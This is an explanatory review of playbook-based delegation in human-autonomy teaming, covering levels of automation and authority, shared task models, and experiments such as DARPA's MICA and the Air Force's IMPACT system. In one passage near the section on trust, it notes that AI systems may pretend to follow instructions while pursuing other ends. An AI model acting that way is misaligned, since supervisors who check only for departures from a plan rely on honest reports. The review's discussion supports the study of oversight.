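# Playbooks in human-autonomy teaming: assigning work between people and machines through pre-specified plays

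## What problem are playbooks meant to solve?

In human-autonomy teaming, people work towards a shared goal with machines that can make some decisions on their own. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, add that the people and machines depend on each other and have distinct roles, so someone has to decide who does what. One way to do this is with a playbook, a set of named plans, or plays, that the team agrees on in advance. When a person calls a play by name, the work shifts among people and machines at once. Researchers developed the approach for a single operator directing several uncrewed vehicles.

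Suppose one operator has four uncrewed aircraft searching a stretch of coast for a boat. The boat appears near one of them and will be out of sight within a minute. One aircraft has to follow it, a second has to get ahead of it, the other two have to spread out to cover the gap, and somebody has to point the cameras. An operator steering by hand can control only one aircraft at a time, and the first will need correcting again before the fourth has received its first command.

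Around 2002, having one person control four aircraft was far from normal practice. Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002), in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, wrote that each uncrewed aircraft then flying over Afghanistan reportedly needed four to five controllers, all fully occupied by low-level control, often with a joystick. At that rate, a team of five aircraft would need 20 to 25 people. They judged, without measuring it, that continuous joystick control of several vehicles demands more attention than a human operator has. Later rules and practice are consistent with that judgement. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on multi-agent automation for engineering and operations, US civil rules still bar one person from handling the controls of more than one small uncrewed aircraft at a time without a waiver, and the normal military arrangement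 has been at least one operator per vehicle.

### From steering to supervising

The obvious remedy is to let the aircraft fly themselves. In this arrangement, called supervisory control, the operator sets tasks and watches the results instead of steering continuously. A person is still involved, and *Human–Autonomy Teaming* points out that automation often turns that person into a supervisor of the machine, which brings its own problems.

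One problem playbooks are meant to solve is that supervising many machines can overload a person. *GURU* cites field studies from a swarm programme run by DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, in which one person supervised 100 robots of mixed types, but the person's measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. More capable planning software does not always solve this. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* describes an experiment by Cummings and colleagues in which software replanned the work of a group of vehicles at three different rates. Rapid replanning could overload the operator, and the whole system then performed worse. *Delegation Interfaces for Human Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Parasuraman and Miller, 2006) adds that automation can impair situation awareness, the person's grasp of what is going on and what will happen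 next.

Even with a good autopilot, somebody has to decide which tasks the person does and which the machine does. Engineers call this function allocation. The division is rarely all or nothing, and researchers have proposed several scales of intermediate steps, called levels of automation. The best-known is Thomas Sheridan's, which has ten levels. At level 7 the machine acts on its own but must tell the person what it did, and at level 10 it acts without needing any approval. Parasuraman and colleagues refined this in 2000 by splitting the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) gives the example of THAAD, a US system for shooting down ballistic missiles. Its automation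 is fairly high for the first three stages and low for the last, so a human controls the firing.

Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, argues that even this is too coarse, and that a machine can have "more automation" in three separate ways, by taking on a broader task, acting with less checking, or controlling more resources. Miller gives the example of an assistant arranging a business trip. An assistant told only that the boss must be in Los Angeles on Monday has more autonomy than one also told which website to use and whether to book a car. The assistant also has more autonomy if bookings don't need the boss's approval, or if the spending limit is higher. The scheme is useful here because it lets a supervisor set the level of automation task by task.

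### Why a fixed division of work fails

Designers have traditionally divided work between people and machines once, before anyone uses the system. They gave each task to whichever did it better, automated whatever they could, or decided based on cost. But the right division can change within minutes.

In a standard example from aviation, which Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo take from work by Wiener in 1988, a flight management computer takes over much of the routine work in cruise, when the crew has time to spare. Then air traffic control changes the runway during the last minutes of descent, and the crew must reprogram the computer when they are busiest.

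In a 1997 experiment, Hilburn and colleagues gave military air traffic controllers a software aid that worked out descent paths for aircraft, and varied only when the aid was on. Pupil and heart-rate measurements showed that the controllers' workload was clearly lower when the aid came on only in heavy traffic than when it was on all the time or only in light traffic.

Fixing automation at a high level doesn't solve the problem either. In a battlefield simulation that Rovira and colleagues reported in 2007, participants had to pick the most dangerous enemy unit and a friendly unit to engage it. A software aid either listed the possible pairings with facts such as distances, or recommended pairings by ranking them, narrowing them to three or naming the best one. Its recommendations were right 80 per cent of the time in one condition and 60 per cent in the other. Good recommendations made people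 faster and more accurate, but bad ones drastically reduced accuracy, though not for people who had only the list of facts. The reduction was greater with the more reliable aid, presumably because people had less reason to check it. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo conclude that in high-risk work the automation of decisions should stay at a moderate level. That is sensible, but the level is still fixed, and people lose some of the speed that good recommendations bring.

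### Who should change the division

Adaptive automation changes its own share of the work during a mission, for example when it detects that the operator is overloaded. With adaptable automation, the operator changes the machine's share. Johnson (2025) treats who can change the allocation, and when, as central to the design of such systems.

There is evidence that adaptive automation helps. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a 2007 simulation in which each participant identified targets seen from an uncrewed aircraft, rerouted a ground robot around obstacles, answered radio messages and watched a map for changes. In one condition, participants did everything themselves. In another, software identified the targets regardless of how participants were doing. In the adaptive condition, the software identified the targets only if a participant had noticed fewer than half of the changes on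 the map. Both kinds of automation lowered workload and improved detection of changes, and the adaptive kind improved detection more.

Adaptive automation does not always reduce workload. In the experiment reported in *What to Automate* (2013), it reduced workload for participants who received auditory alerts but increased workload for those whose driving it took over.

The more basic objection is that an adaptive system may take over a task, or hand it back, at a moment the operator did not choose and could not foresee. Billings and Woods warned about this in 1994. Operators who are proud of their manual skill may also refuse to let a computer decide when they use it. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo took the warning seriously but noted that several simulation studies had found no loss of situation awareness. They were unsure whether that would hold outside the laboratory.

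*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) reports a US Army experiment in which 24 Army aviators handled four cockpit-like tasks at once while software estimated their workload from the known demands of those tasks. In half of the sessions, the software took over a task when the estimate ran too high. In the other half, it suggested doing so, and the aviator switched the automation on. When the aviators made the switch themselves, they understood the situation much better across the handovers, and their reliance on the software was better calibrated. The experiment did not quite test adaptable automation, because the software still chose the moment and the task, and the aviator could only agree or decline. The results do suggest that it helps to get the operator's consent before automating a task.

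In the same experiment, displays that explained what the software was doing and why raised workload, though Vogl and colleagues had expected them to lower it. Explanations add reading to an already busy cockpit. This result casts doubt on trying to fix the problem by having the software explain itself while it stays in charge.

Both options therefore have drawbacks. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo credit the clearest statement of the trade-off to Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*. Letting the software decide what to automate and when saves the person work, but makes the machine less predictable than if the person decided. Similarly, the more a supervisor leaves to a subordinate, the more work the supervisor saves, but the harder it is to predict exactly what the subordinate will do.

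Miller and Parasuraman propose that the person should choose a point on this scale each time, rather than looking for the one best point. The person does this by delegating, which means giving the machine a task, some authority over how to do it, and resources to do it with. Miller's 2005 paper shows that the choice can differ for each part of a task, using the example of photographing a target from an uncrewed aircraft. The operator might insist on approving the plan for getting an aircraft into the air, leave the flight to the target entirely to the software, and ask only for a recommendation about taking the photograph. Miller adds that delegating saves no work unless the person gives the machine some authority.

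Miller and Parasuraman based their 2007 proposal on an analysis of how people delegate to each other and on a prototype. In the same year, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo called the experimental support preliminary and doubted that anyone yet knew whether the benefits would hold under high workload and stress. They also kept an exception for emergencies, in which certain protective responses could start without the crew's permission, since an operator who is unconscious or overloaded cannot delegate.

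### The quarterback

The remaining problem is the extra work of deciding what to delegate. Delegating helps only if it takes less time than steering the aircraft directly. An operator who must specify, for each of four aircraft, which tasks it should do and how much freedom it has in doing them will be too slow to catch the boat.

Miller, Funk and colleagues drew their solution from team sports. In American football, the quarterback directs the attack while playing in it. With opponents closing in, there is no time to tell each teammate where to run, so the quarterback calls a play. Everyone knows from practice what the team is trying to do and what sort of behaviour counts as doing it. The quarterback can therefore control the team at a higher level, without commanding every movement. A coach on the sidelines also calls plays, but the quarterback is a closer match for the operators these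 researchers had in mind, such as a pilot who must fly one aircraft while directing others, or a soldier searching a building.

A sports team can call a play with a word or a gesture during the game because it has already done the slower work of agreeing on what each name means. *Trust and Delegation* (Miller, 2014) gives the example of the "Hail Mary", a play in which many players run far downfield and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. Countless patterns of running would qualify, and a quarterback who calls the play without further instruction leaves the choice of pattern to the runners. A quarterback who wants four particular players to run particular routes can say so, which takes a few more seconds. The person can therefore still choose how much to delegate, and the quickest option takes almost no effort. That option is also fairly predictable, since everybody knows what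 a Hail Mary looks like and a running play would not count as one.

However, football players also rely on a great deal of knowledge that no playbook contains. Miller remarks that a captain never has to tell the team not to shoot the opposing players, even though that might be effective, because they all know the rules of the game and of the society around it. Very little of this shared knowledge was built into software of the time, apart from precautions such as flying back to a set point when the control signal drops out. A playbook for machines works only to the extent that the machines can fill the gaps in a short instruction sensibly, as human teammates can.

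### From tasking interfaces to DARPA's vehicle teams

Efforts to fit automation to its user predate the sports comparison. Miller and Dorneich (2006), in *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition*, trace them to the early 1980s, when the US Air Force began developing systems that managed information and automation to suit the person using them. A later Army system that grew out of this work, the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, adjusted its help to helicopter pilots according to the mission and had passed flight tests by 1999.

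In that year Miller, Pelican and Goldman published a paper on "tasking interfaces" for uncrewed combat aircraft, an early statement of the idea that operators should delegate to machines much as they delegate to people. A prototype playbook for teams of such aircraft followed in 2000. By 2002 the work had become part of a DARPA programme called Mixed-Initiative Control of Automata teams, or MICA. "Mixed initiative" means that both the person and the software can contribute to the plan. MICA's aim was for one person to control five or more uncrewed combat aircraft in a realistic military simulation, a job that would normally have required twenty or more people at the time. In *Providing Appropriate Situation Awareness within a Mixed-Initiative Control System*, a companion paper from the same team, Whitlow, Dorneich and colleagues (2002) assumed that the future of air combat lay with people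 controlling large teams of these aircraft.

The early software fell short of this aim. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes one prototype that let an operator produce a workable plan for several aircraft attacking an airfield by making as few as five selections on a screen. The operator made those selections on the ground before take-off. Calling plays for aircraft already in the air, as the operator with the vanishing boat would need to do, was still under development.

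## What does a play settle in advance, and what does it leave open?

When a commander tells a squadron that today's mission is a ground attack, the pilots already know most of what they will do. They will fly to the target area, attack and come home. They know roughly how long that takes and which equipment suits it. They also know what the commander still has to tell them, such as the target, and which decisions they will make themselves in the air. Miller and colleagues wanted planning software to take part in a briefing like this much as a pilot can. That requires the person and the software to share a description of what each named task involves.

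Their description is a shared task model, a hierarchy of tasks and sub-tasks that the person and the planning software both use. Miller and Parasuraman later argued that people cannot delegate to machines without one. The model sets out what the machines can do, because the person will use it to give them orders, whereas the task analyses that human-factors engineers usually produce set out what the human does.

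### How the model describes a task

Miller and colleagues illustrate the idea with part of a hypothetical model for uncrewed combat aircraft. At the top is a single parent task, Perform Mission. Below it are three alternative kinds of mission: air attack, ground attack and combat air patrol, which means guarding a stretch of sky. Any mission has to include at least one of them, and generally the aircraft can do only one at a time. Ground Attack then breaks down as follows:

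- Ingress (flying to the target area), required
  - Take Off, required and always first
  - Assemble, optional, but before Fly to Objective if the plan includes it
  - Fly to Objective
- Defense Suppression, optional, by one of three methods: artillery support, a decoy or an auxiliary attack
- Target Attack, required
- Egress (flying out again), required

The model fixes the order of sub-tasks only where the order matters. In Airfield Denial, a similar mission that aims to put an enemy airfield out of use, the aircraft may suppress the air defences before or during the attack.

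A commander who orders a Ground Attack and adds nothing has settled that there will be an ingress, an attack and an egress. The order leaves open whether to suppress the defences, and whether to use a decoy or artillery. Pilots also know from the name that some sub-tasks will not be part of the mission, because a mission that included them would have a different name.

This breakdown has two stopping points. The human primitive task is the lowest level at which an operator can give orders or would want to. The automation primitive task is the lowest level at which the planning software has to reason. Both depend on the application. One operator may need to order a particular speed, while another never needs anything finer than "move to this position". In either case, some part of the machine has to work out flap settings, trim tabs and fuel flow. The two levels can coincide, but the machine's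 is usually lower, and the machine handles everything in between, however detailed the operator's orders are.

### Filling in a template

Before planning begins, each task in the model is a template, which Miller and colleagues define as a range of behaviours that people have agreed to label with the task's name. Achieve Speed, for example, covers every speed the aircraft can reach. To plan a particular mission, someone has to choose between tasks wherever the model offers alternatives and fill in values such as the location of the objective.

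Unlike a default, which applies unless the operator changes it, a template leaves choices open. In the prototype that Miller and colleagues describe, an operator who opened the Ingress task got a blank form with choices, such as flying in formation or dispersed, and limits on altitude at take-off. An operator who left the form blank left those choices to the software. The resulting ingress could differ from one mission to the next, and each version would still satisfy the order.

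The operator needs a partial plan with enough detail for the software to complete it. "Fly a mission" is too little to act on. A complete specification would include entries such as a flap setting of 3.17 degrees at 13:42:27.16, and it would be out of date long before the aircraft took off. In practice, the only complete specifications are records of missions already flown. How much detail is enough depends on the software. One route planner may need waypoints, while a better one might need only the name of the task and a few details. For Airfield Denial, the prototype required a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The operator could choose the aircraft or let the software choose them.

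Miller and colleagues often required the human to choose the target even where the planning software could have chosen it, so technical limits do not explain all of these requirements. A designer can reserve some of a play's open details for the person, and in a weapon system that may be the designer's most important decision about the play.

Plays called in flight are labels for tasks in the middle of the hierarchy. A pilot might order an uncrewed wingman to "Reconnoiter" and name an area. The order takes only a moment to give and sets off complicated behaviour, but it leaves the wingman free to compute a suitable path and speed. A play for catching the vanishing boat could specify the four jobs involved and leave open which aircraft does which. If one aircraft is low on fuel and the software has no record of that, the operator will want to make the assignments.

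How much to leave open also depends on who gives the order. Miller and colleagues expected a senior officer with many aircraft to delegate only at the upper levels of the hierarchy, and a captain with a few aircraft to want to review even the lowest levels.

### Five ways to give an instruction

In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller lists five ways to tell a machine what to do, including picking a task from the model. Each places a different duty on the subordinate.

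A supervisor can give a subordinate a goal, which is a condition to bring about by any means available, or a whole or partial plan, which the subordinate must follow regardless of how things turn out. The supervisor can also prohibit certain actions or conditions, or require the plan to include certain ones. A subordinate that cannot comply with one of these instructions must report that it can't. The supervisor can also set priorities by stating how much various outcomes are worth, and the subordinate must do as well as it can by that measure.

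Goals and plans can lead to different behaviour. If a boat turns away, an aircraft whose goal is to keep it in view should leave its search pattern, while an aircraft ordered to fly the pattern should continue. Sports plays combine goals and plans. Miller's early software was closer to pure plans. Its tasks implied their goals, but the model did not represent the goals separately, so an operator could order an airfield-denial mission but could not order the destruction of an airfield by whatever method worked. Miller thought that interleaving goals with tasks, as Sewell and Geddes had done in 1990, would fix this with a slight change to the model. Prohibitions needed less work. The interface had to let the operator rule out a valley or a type of munition, and the planner had to exclude it.

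As of the 2005 paper, the playbook prototypes handled only plans and requirements. Priorities were used in a separate system that allocated network capacity on a battlefield. In that system, a commander gave each kind of request an importance value in advance. Requests for weather information might get 0.2 in general, but 0.8 if they came from a zone reconnaissance task and were for data sent from a particular satellite to a particular division. The software compared each request with the commander's priority statements, normally starting with the most specific, and assigned the value from the first match. Higher-level commanders also had priorities, and each could decide whether their value acted as a ceiling or a floor on a subordinate's value or was combined with it.

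Priorities are vaguer than the other kinds of instruction, and Miller expected commanders to get better results by being more specific when they could. But a commander can set priorities long beforehand, even for situations nobody has imagined. Plays lack this advantage, because someone has to imagine a situation before writing a play for it. Miller thought it would be fairly easy to join the two systems, because a commander who calls one unit's task the most important has already implied who should get fuel and bandwidth first. However, nobody had joined them yet, and neither system had been rigorously tested with human operators. Miller also conceded that delegating to a poorly trained or badly matched subordinate can make more work than it saves.

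### Who may act without asking

A person can give a machine a task, a plan and a list of prohibitions without settling whether it has to ask before acting. Miller's 2005 paper on adaptive automation addresses this by describing any act of delegation along three dimensions, which correspond to the three ways the business traveller's assistant could have more autonomy.

Abstraction is how high the delegated task sits in the hierarchy. Overflying a target is more abstract than flying to a waypoint. Aggregation is how much equipment the subordinate may use, and which, such as one sensor, one aircraft or a whole squadron. Authority is how far the subordinate may decide and act without informing the supervisor or asking for approval. It applies separately to the task and to the equipment, so fully describing a delegation takes four settings. For the same task, software might be free to use its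 own company's aircraft but have to ask before using the battalion's.

Miller proposes seven levels of authority:

1. **Full.** The subordinate decides how to do the task and does it, and need not tell anyone.
2. **Inform.** The subordinate decides and acts, but has to report what it did. The supervisor cannot stop it.
3. **Override.** The subordinate reports and goes ahead, and the supervisor may step in and change any part of the plan.
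4. **Approval.** The subordinate makes one or more plans, and cannot carry any of them out until the supervisor approves one.
5. **Recommend.** The subordinate suggests courses of action. The supervisor chooses one and decides who carries it out.
6. **Monitor.** The supervisor plans and acts, while the subordinate watches and offers criticism or improvements.
7. **None.** The supervisor keeps the task. Miller includes this only for completeness.

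Override can be hard to use in practice. It may include an agreed delay in which the subordinate waits for an objection, but Miller warns that a person may not intervene in time, and that intervening halfway through a manoeuvre could make the system unstable.

The photograph example from the previous section, a play called Overfly Target, shows how the levels work together. Its sub-tasks are Achieve Airborne, Fly to Target, Photograph Target and Destage (presumably the withdrawal afterwards). Miller gives each sub-task a different level of authority, though one would normally expect them all to have the same level as the parent task. In this example, the decisions would fall as follows.

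| Sub-task | Authority | The machine decides | The person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieve Airborne | Approval | Which aircraft to propose, and whether to launch it or take over one already flying | Whether the proposal goes ahead |
| Fly to Target | Full | The route and every waypoint on it | Nothing further |
| Photograph Target | Recommend | Which ways of taking the picture to suggest | Which one to use, and whether the person or the machine carries it out |
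| Destage | Inform | How to do it, with a report to the person | Nothing further |

The person can still add stipulations to any of these. Even with full authority over the flight, the machine may not choose a route through an area the person has ruled out beforehand.

Choosing four levels of authority for every call would defeat the purpose of a quick call, so Miller suggests setting defaults. Some defaults depend on what is feasible. If the system gives a person no way to inspect individual flight-control commands, the machine must have Full or Inform authority over them. Other defaults come from policy. If standing rules of engagement require a human to approve every weapons release, no operator can give the machine more than Approval authority for a task that includes one, in any play. People who did not write a play may therefore decide part of what it settles in advance.

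All of this was still a proposal in 2005, when Miller admitted that the playbook software had so far largely ignored authority. The software could make any plan that met the operator's stipulations, using any equipment it had access to, and it submitted the plan for approval before or while carrying it out.

### Is it wise to mix levels of authority?

If authority changes from one sub-task to the next, the person has to remember which level applies to each. US Air Force researchers tested something close to this in a programme from 2008 to 2013. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a simulation in which one person supervised several uncrewed aircraft. When new imaging tasks came in, the participant assigned them to the aircraft and then rerouted the aircraft to match. Each step could be highly automated or have a low level of automation,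 which left many selections to make by hand.

Participants finished both steps faster, on average, when the two steps had similar levels of automation than when one was high and the other low. Because participants had reported fairly low workload, the researchers ran a second experiment with harder and more frequent tasks. Performance on several tasks was again better with similar levels. The researchers also found evidence of mode errors, in which people act on a false belief about what the automation is currently set to do. Ruff and Calhoun conclude that finely adjusting automation within a mission could cancel out its benefit.

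This is a problem for Overfly Target, which has four sub-tasks at four different levels. But the experiments compared levels of automation on two linked steps, not Miller's levels of authority within a play the participants had rehearsed. A crew that had flown Overfly Target fifty times with the same settings might easily remember that the machine needs approval to launch but not to choose the route. If so, it would be better to fix the settings in the play than to choose them at each call, but this is a guess, since neither experiment tested it.

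Recent naval work favours mixing. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch applied-research organisation TNO, examines how a person should supervise a fleet of uncrewed boats. It presents its solutions as team design patterns, which are reusable templates for dividing roles and responsibilities between people and machines, each with its advantages and drawbacks. It splits a decision into four stages (observe, orient, decide and act) and grades the automation on eight levels adapted from a NASA scale. These range from level 1, where the human does everything, to level 8, where the human sets the mission's goal and then cannot even get a progress report.

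At level 5, called "play delegation", the human supplies goals and constraints, the machine selects the most suitable play from a set that people have defined in advance, and the human has a limited time to veto it. This differs from a quarterback calling a play, because the machine makes the choice. The person doesn't have to choose, but loses some of the predictability that a named play offers, since they no longer know which play is coming.

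Van Tuijn and colleagues' three patterns used other levels. In one, the whole decision ran at level 4, where the machine proposes tasks and the human selects among them. In another, it ran at level 6, where the machine ranks the options and starts on the best one, and the human can intervene only after it has started. The researchers built an interface for each pattern and had two naval operations experts judge them in a scenario that rose from low urgency to an acute threat. The experts had no clear favourite and saw strengths in each level in different situations.

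The researchers then designed a third pattern that mixed the two levels. The machine gathers and interprets the sensor data largely on its own, but the operator can view the unfiltered data. The machine then proposes ranked actions with its reasons, and the operator can overrule the ranking with their own action. The machine performs routine manoeuvres automatically, such as keeping the boats out of each other's way, but waits for the operator on actions that are critical to safety or could escalate a confrontation. Two more experts judged this pattern, and again the level they preferred depended on the stage of the decision and on the context.

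Van Tuijn and colleagues take the evaluations as confirmation that mixed patterns best fit operational, legal and technical realities. Four people's opinions are weak support for that, and the researchers write that the claims for the mixed pattern still need full evaluation. They also list mode confusion among its drawbacks. Their result is compatible with the Air Force one, because experts may sensibly want different levels at different stages and operators may still lose track of them. The naval work did not measure how often operators lose track.

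The mixed pattern shows why exact definitions of authority matter. In the worked-out version, an action under "human-approved execution" goes ahead when the operator approves it or when a visible countdown runs out. The action can therefore start without approval while the operator is busy with another boat. By Miller's definitions, an action that starts unless somebody objects falls under Override authority, not Approval. A rule that a human must approve every weapons release would prohibit the countdown, even if the label on the screen still read "human-approved".

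### Why a name can support trust

Miller's *Trust and Delegation* also claims that plays help people trust machines to the right degree. Miller defines trust, following Lee and See (2004), as the attitude that someone or something will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain. Calling a play makes those goals clearer to both sides. It also creates a sort of contract, under which a subordinate is not blamed for the result if it stays within the space the supervisor has delegated.

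Calling a play gives the supervisor a standard for judging the subordinate. If an aircraft departs from the play, the supervisor can ask whether it received the order, whether both sides understood the terms the same way, and whether it was capable of the task. Over many calls, the supervisor learns which subordinates are reliable for which plays and can choose among them accordingly. Without an agreed play, an aircraft's odd behaviour is much harder to interpret, because it may have been a reasonable response to a vague order.

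Shared expectations also reduce how much the supervisor has to watch. In Miller's example, an anaesthesiologist supervising several subordinates reviews their plans at the start, hears periodic updates, and otherwise wants to be interrupted only when something departs significantly from the plan. An operator with four aircraft could work the same way, but only if the software can detect a departure, which requires a record of how the play was supposed to go.

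Miller adds that delegating to machines avoids a common source of mistrust between people, because machines "to date at least" had never pretended to follow instructions while pursuing other ends. Miller was describing the automation of 2014, and this is no longer a safe assumption about AI systems in general. The rest of Miller's argument does not depend on it, but a supervisor who checks only for departures from the plan is relying on honest reports.

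The more serious difficulty is the unspoken knowledge behind a short instruction, which Miller calls the "backplane". A good quarterback who has called a Hail Mary but cannot get the throw away runs with the ball instead. That is no longer a Hail Mary, but the team is glad of it because the purpose was to gain ground. A good subordinate likewise sometimes leaves the play. The play's name does not specify when to do this, so the supervisor has to trust the subordinate's judgement. Miller accepts that in any moderately complex system, the mixture of spoken instructions and unspoken assumptions will sometimes produce surprises. People will still have to learn how a machine behaves in situations its instructions don't cover, by understanding how it works and watching what it does, as they do with other people.

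Miller offers this as an argument and reports no experiment on whether operators who call plays trust their machines more accurately. The argument is most convincing where the unspoken part is small and designers can write it down. Many control systems already include parts of it, such as an alert when an aircraft has only enough fuel left to get home. Miller wants designers to connect these parts to the plays, so that the pilot gets a warning before the aircraft starts a play that would use up that reserve.

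## What happens after a play is called?

In the 2002 design by Miller and colleagues, a call first reaches the interface, which records the play and the operator's stipulations. A planner called the mission analysis component then checks them and fills in the rest of the plan. It compares the play with the fuel on board before the aircraft sets off, so that the pilot can be warned if the play would use up the fuel reserve. An event handling component adjusts the plan while the aircraft carry it out, and ordinary control software moves the aircraft.

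### From a click to a moving aircraft

In the prototype, the operator first clicks on a type of mission, such as Airfield Denial. The operator can then use a menu to hand the whole task to the planner or to fill in more of it first. To set the target, the operator picks the target entry from the menu and clicks on a map. A spoken "go there" would be ambiguous, because the same spot could be a target, a staging point or a place to meet afterwards, but the menu choice makes clear which one the operator means.

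The interface can also prevent operators from giving some bad orders. While the operator builds the plan, the mission analysis component keeps checking which sub-tasks are still possible, and the menus can leave out the impossible ones or grey them out. Miller and colleagues wanted problems to show up early, so that operators would not waste effort detailing a plan that could never work.

The component plans by breaking tasks down, a method called hierarchical task network planning. It replaces each task with sub-tasks that would accomplish it, and repeats this until the event handling software can accept everything left. It also tracks limited resources and deadlines, so a choice in one part of the plan removes options elsewhere. For example, if the operator commits an aircraft to the attack, the planner cannot use it as a decoy at the same time.

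When the operator presses the "Finish Plan" button, the component fills in whatever is missing, choosing among the workable plans by how they use resources. It has to keep every stipulation. If no plan can satisfy them all, for instance because the targets are farther away than the fuel allows, it reports the problem and the operator can withdraw a stipulation. This is much better than dropping one without telling the operator, because an operator who has ruled out a valley and then learns that there is no other route can decide whether avoiding the valley matters more than the mission.

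A diagram of the architecture labels the finished plans "provably correct". Any such proof applies only to the model, and Miller and colleagues claim only that a plan is feasible given the constraints represented in the component. If the model's fuel figure is wrong, a plan can pass every check and still leave an aircraft short of fuel.

Once the operator has an acceptable plan, it goes to the event handling component, which adjusts it moment by moment during the flight. If another aircraft crossed the route, for example, this component could steer around it and rejoin the plan without the operator's input. Miller and colleagues describe how it works in earlier publications, but their 2002 paper does not specify when it should stop adjusting a plan and refer back to the operator. If that threshold is too low, someone managing four aircraft will be interrupted constantly, and if it is too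 high, an aircraft can drift far from the original plan before the operator finds out.

The control software at the end of the chain is conventional and accepts only the lowest-level tasks in the model. Operators often cannot give orders at that level because doing so could make the aircraft unstable. Miller and colleagues were still studying how to pass tasks between person and machine in flight without causing instability. They had built their prototype on a simulation of uncrewed F-16s but did not yet have one rich enough to test it with human operators.

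### One call in IMPACT

The US Air Force Research Laboratory later led the development of a fuller system, called IMPACT, and did test it with people. One operator manages uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats that defend a simulated military base. Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, describe it as combining several advances in automation, including software that allocates vehicles, plans routes and recommends courses of action, with an interface for calling plays.

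Suppose a commander sends the operator a chat message asking for a look at a building. *Evaluation of Interface Modality for Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Calhoun, Ruff and colleagues, 2017) describes several ways to call the play. The operator can click or touch an icon for air surveillance and then pick the building from a list or a map, or hold down a foot pedal and say the name of the play and the place. In a later version, right-clicking on the building opens a ring of icons showing only the plays relevant there. The operator has to supply only the type of play and the location.

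An intelligent agent then recommends a vehicle based on factors such as estimated travel time, fuel use and environmental conditions. A cooperative control algorithm, which is software for coordinating the movements of several vehicles, finds the quickest way to reach the building without entering no-fly zones. The route appears on the map as a dashed line to show that the play is still under development.

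The operator can accept this proposal or change it, for example by choosing a different vehicle or camera, or by asking for a plan with low impact. The operator may know something the software doesn't. Calhoun and colleagues give the example of current visibility, which can determine which vehicle and sensor to send. When the operator clicks a check mark, the line becomes solid and the vehicle leaves its patrol. On Miller's scale, this is Approval authority.

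After that, a third piece of software monitors the play. Frost, Ruff and Behymer (2022), in *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*, give the example of an alert to the operator that the vehicle won't arrive on time. The operator can also edit a play under way, for example by telling the aircraft to fly in a figure of eight. Each play has its own colour on the map, shared by all the vehicles taking part.

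An operator who wants more control in IMPACT can build a play from the ground up with little help from the software, or steer a vehicle by keyboard and mouse. *Enabling human-autonomy teaming with multi-unmanned vehicle control interfaces* (Calhoun, Bartik and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a range from manual to fully autonomous control that the operator can apply differently to each vehicle and task. In these tests, a separate sensor operator interpreted the pictures from the vehicles. That role was simulated in the first experiment and played by a member of the research team in the second.

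### What the IMPACT tests found

Calhoun and colleagues (2017) reported two experiments with people who had experience with uncrewed vehicles or base defense. The second experiment used a larger, revised version of the system.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 7, of whom 6 finished | 8 |
| Vehicles per operator | 6 | 12 |
| Plays available | 13 | 25 |
| Test missions per participant | One of 20 minutes | Four of 60 minutes, two of them with IMPACT |
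| Compared with another system? | No | Yes, with a baseline that had no play-based interfaces |

In the second experiment, participants flew two missions with IMPACT and two with the baseline, which represented the best control stations of the time. The researchers varied the number and timing of tasks and balanced the order in which participants used the two systems. With IMPACT, participants did better on several measures of mission performance and needed significantly fewer mouse clicks to carry out plays. They also rated it as more usable. Draper and colleagues conclude that the approach helps people manage a dozen simulated vehicles effectively.

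This is encouraging, but eight people is a small sample, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of plays. IMPACT also gave operators a task list, vehicle recommendations and answers to spoken questions, any of which could account for part of the advantage. The operators also had a full day of training, so the result is less informative about how a newcomer would manage.

The operators called plays 388 times across the sixteen hours of missions with IMPACT, or about once every two and a half minutes per operator. At that rate, any delay in calling a play adds up quickly.

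The developers had expected people to switch between mouse, touch and speech as it suited them, because users in earlier research had mostly preferred having a choice. But in the first experiment, participants relied heavily on the mouse. Only two used speech during the mission and only one used touch, and nobody completed a play correctly by touch. Among plays called correctly, speech and mouse differed by an average of just 2.5 seconds, so speech was not inherently slow. People avoided it because it was unreliable, with the software getting about 22 per cent of words wrong even when participants used phrases it was designed to recognise.

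Calhoun and colleagues responded by enlarging the touch icons, replacing the touchscreen and expanding the speech vocabulary from 84 words to 322. Even so, only three of the 388 calls in the second experiment used speech, and none used touch. The error rate for permitted phrases was 23.4 per cent, slightly worse than before, although the paper calls it slightly better. The new touchscreen may have made touch harder to use by putting more of the display out of comfortable reach.

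Operators still chose speech to get most of the information they needed to answer the commander's questions, such as how long it would take to get vehicles to a gate. Asking which vehicle could reach the flight line fastest was easier than working it out from the map. Calhoun and colleagues recommended expanding these spoken queries and improving speech recognition. They also suggested combining speech with drawing on the map, so that an operator could mark a spot and say "loiter here for 10 min". Improving speech control seems better than abandoning it, because a pilot flying an aircraft might not have hands and eyes free for the screen, as the operators in these experiments did.

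IMPACT also alerts the operator when a play may be needed. *Collaboration Interface Supporting Human-Autonomy Teaming for Unmanned Vehicle Management* (Frost, Calhoun and colleagues, 2019) describes a Task Manager in which an agent turns events reported by chat into icons. These icons direct the operator to the necessary actions and show which tasks are urgent, recent or complete.

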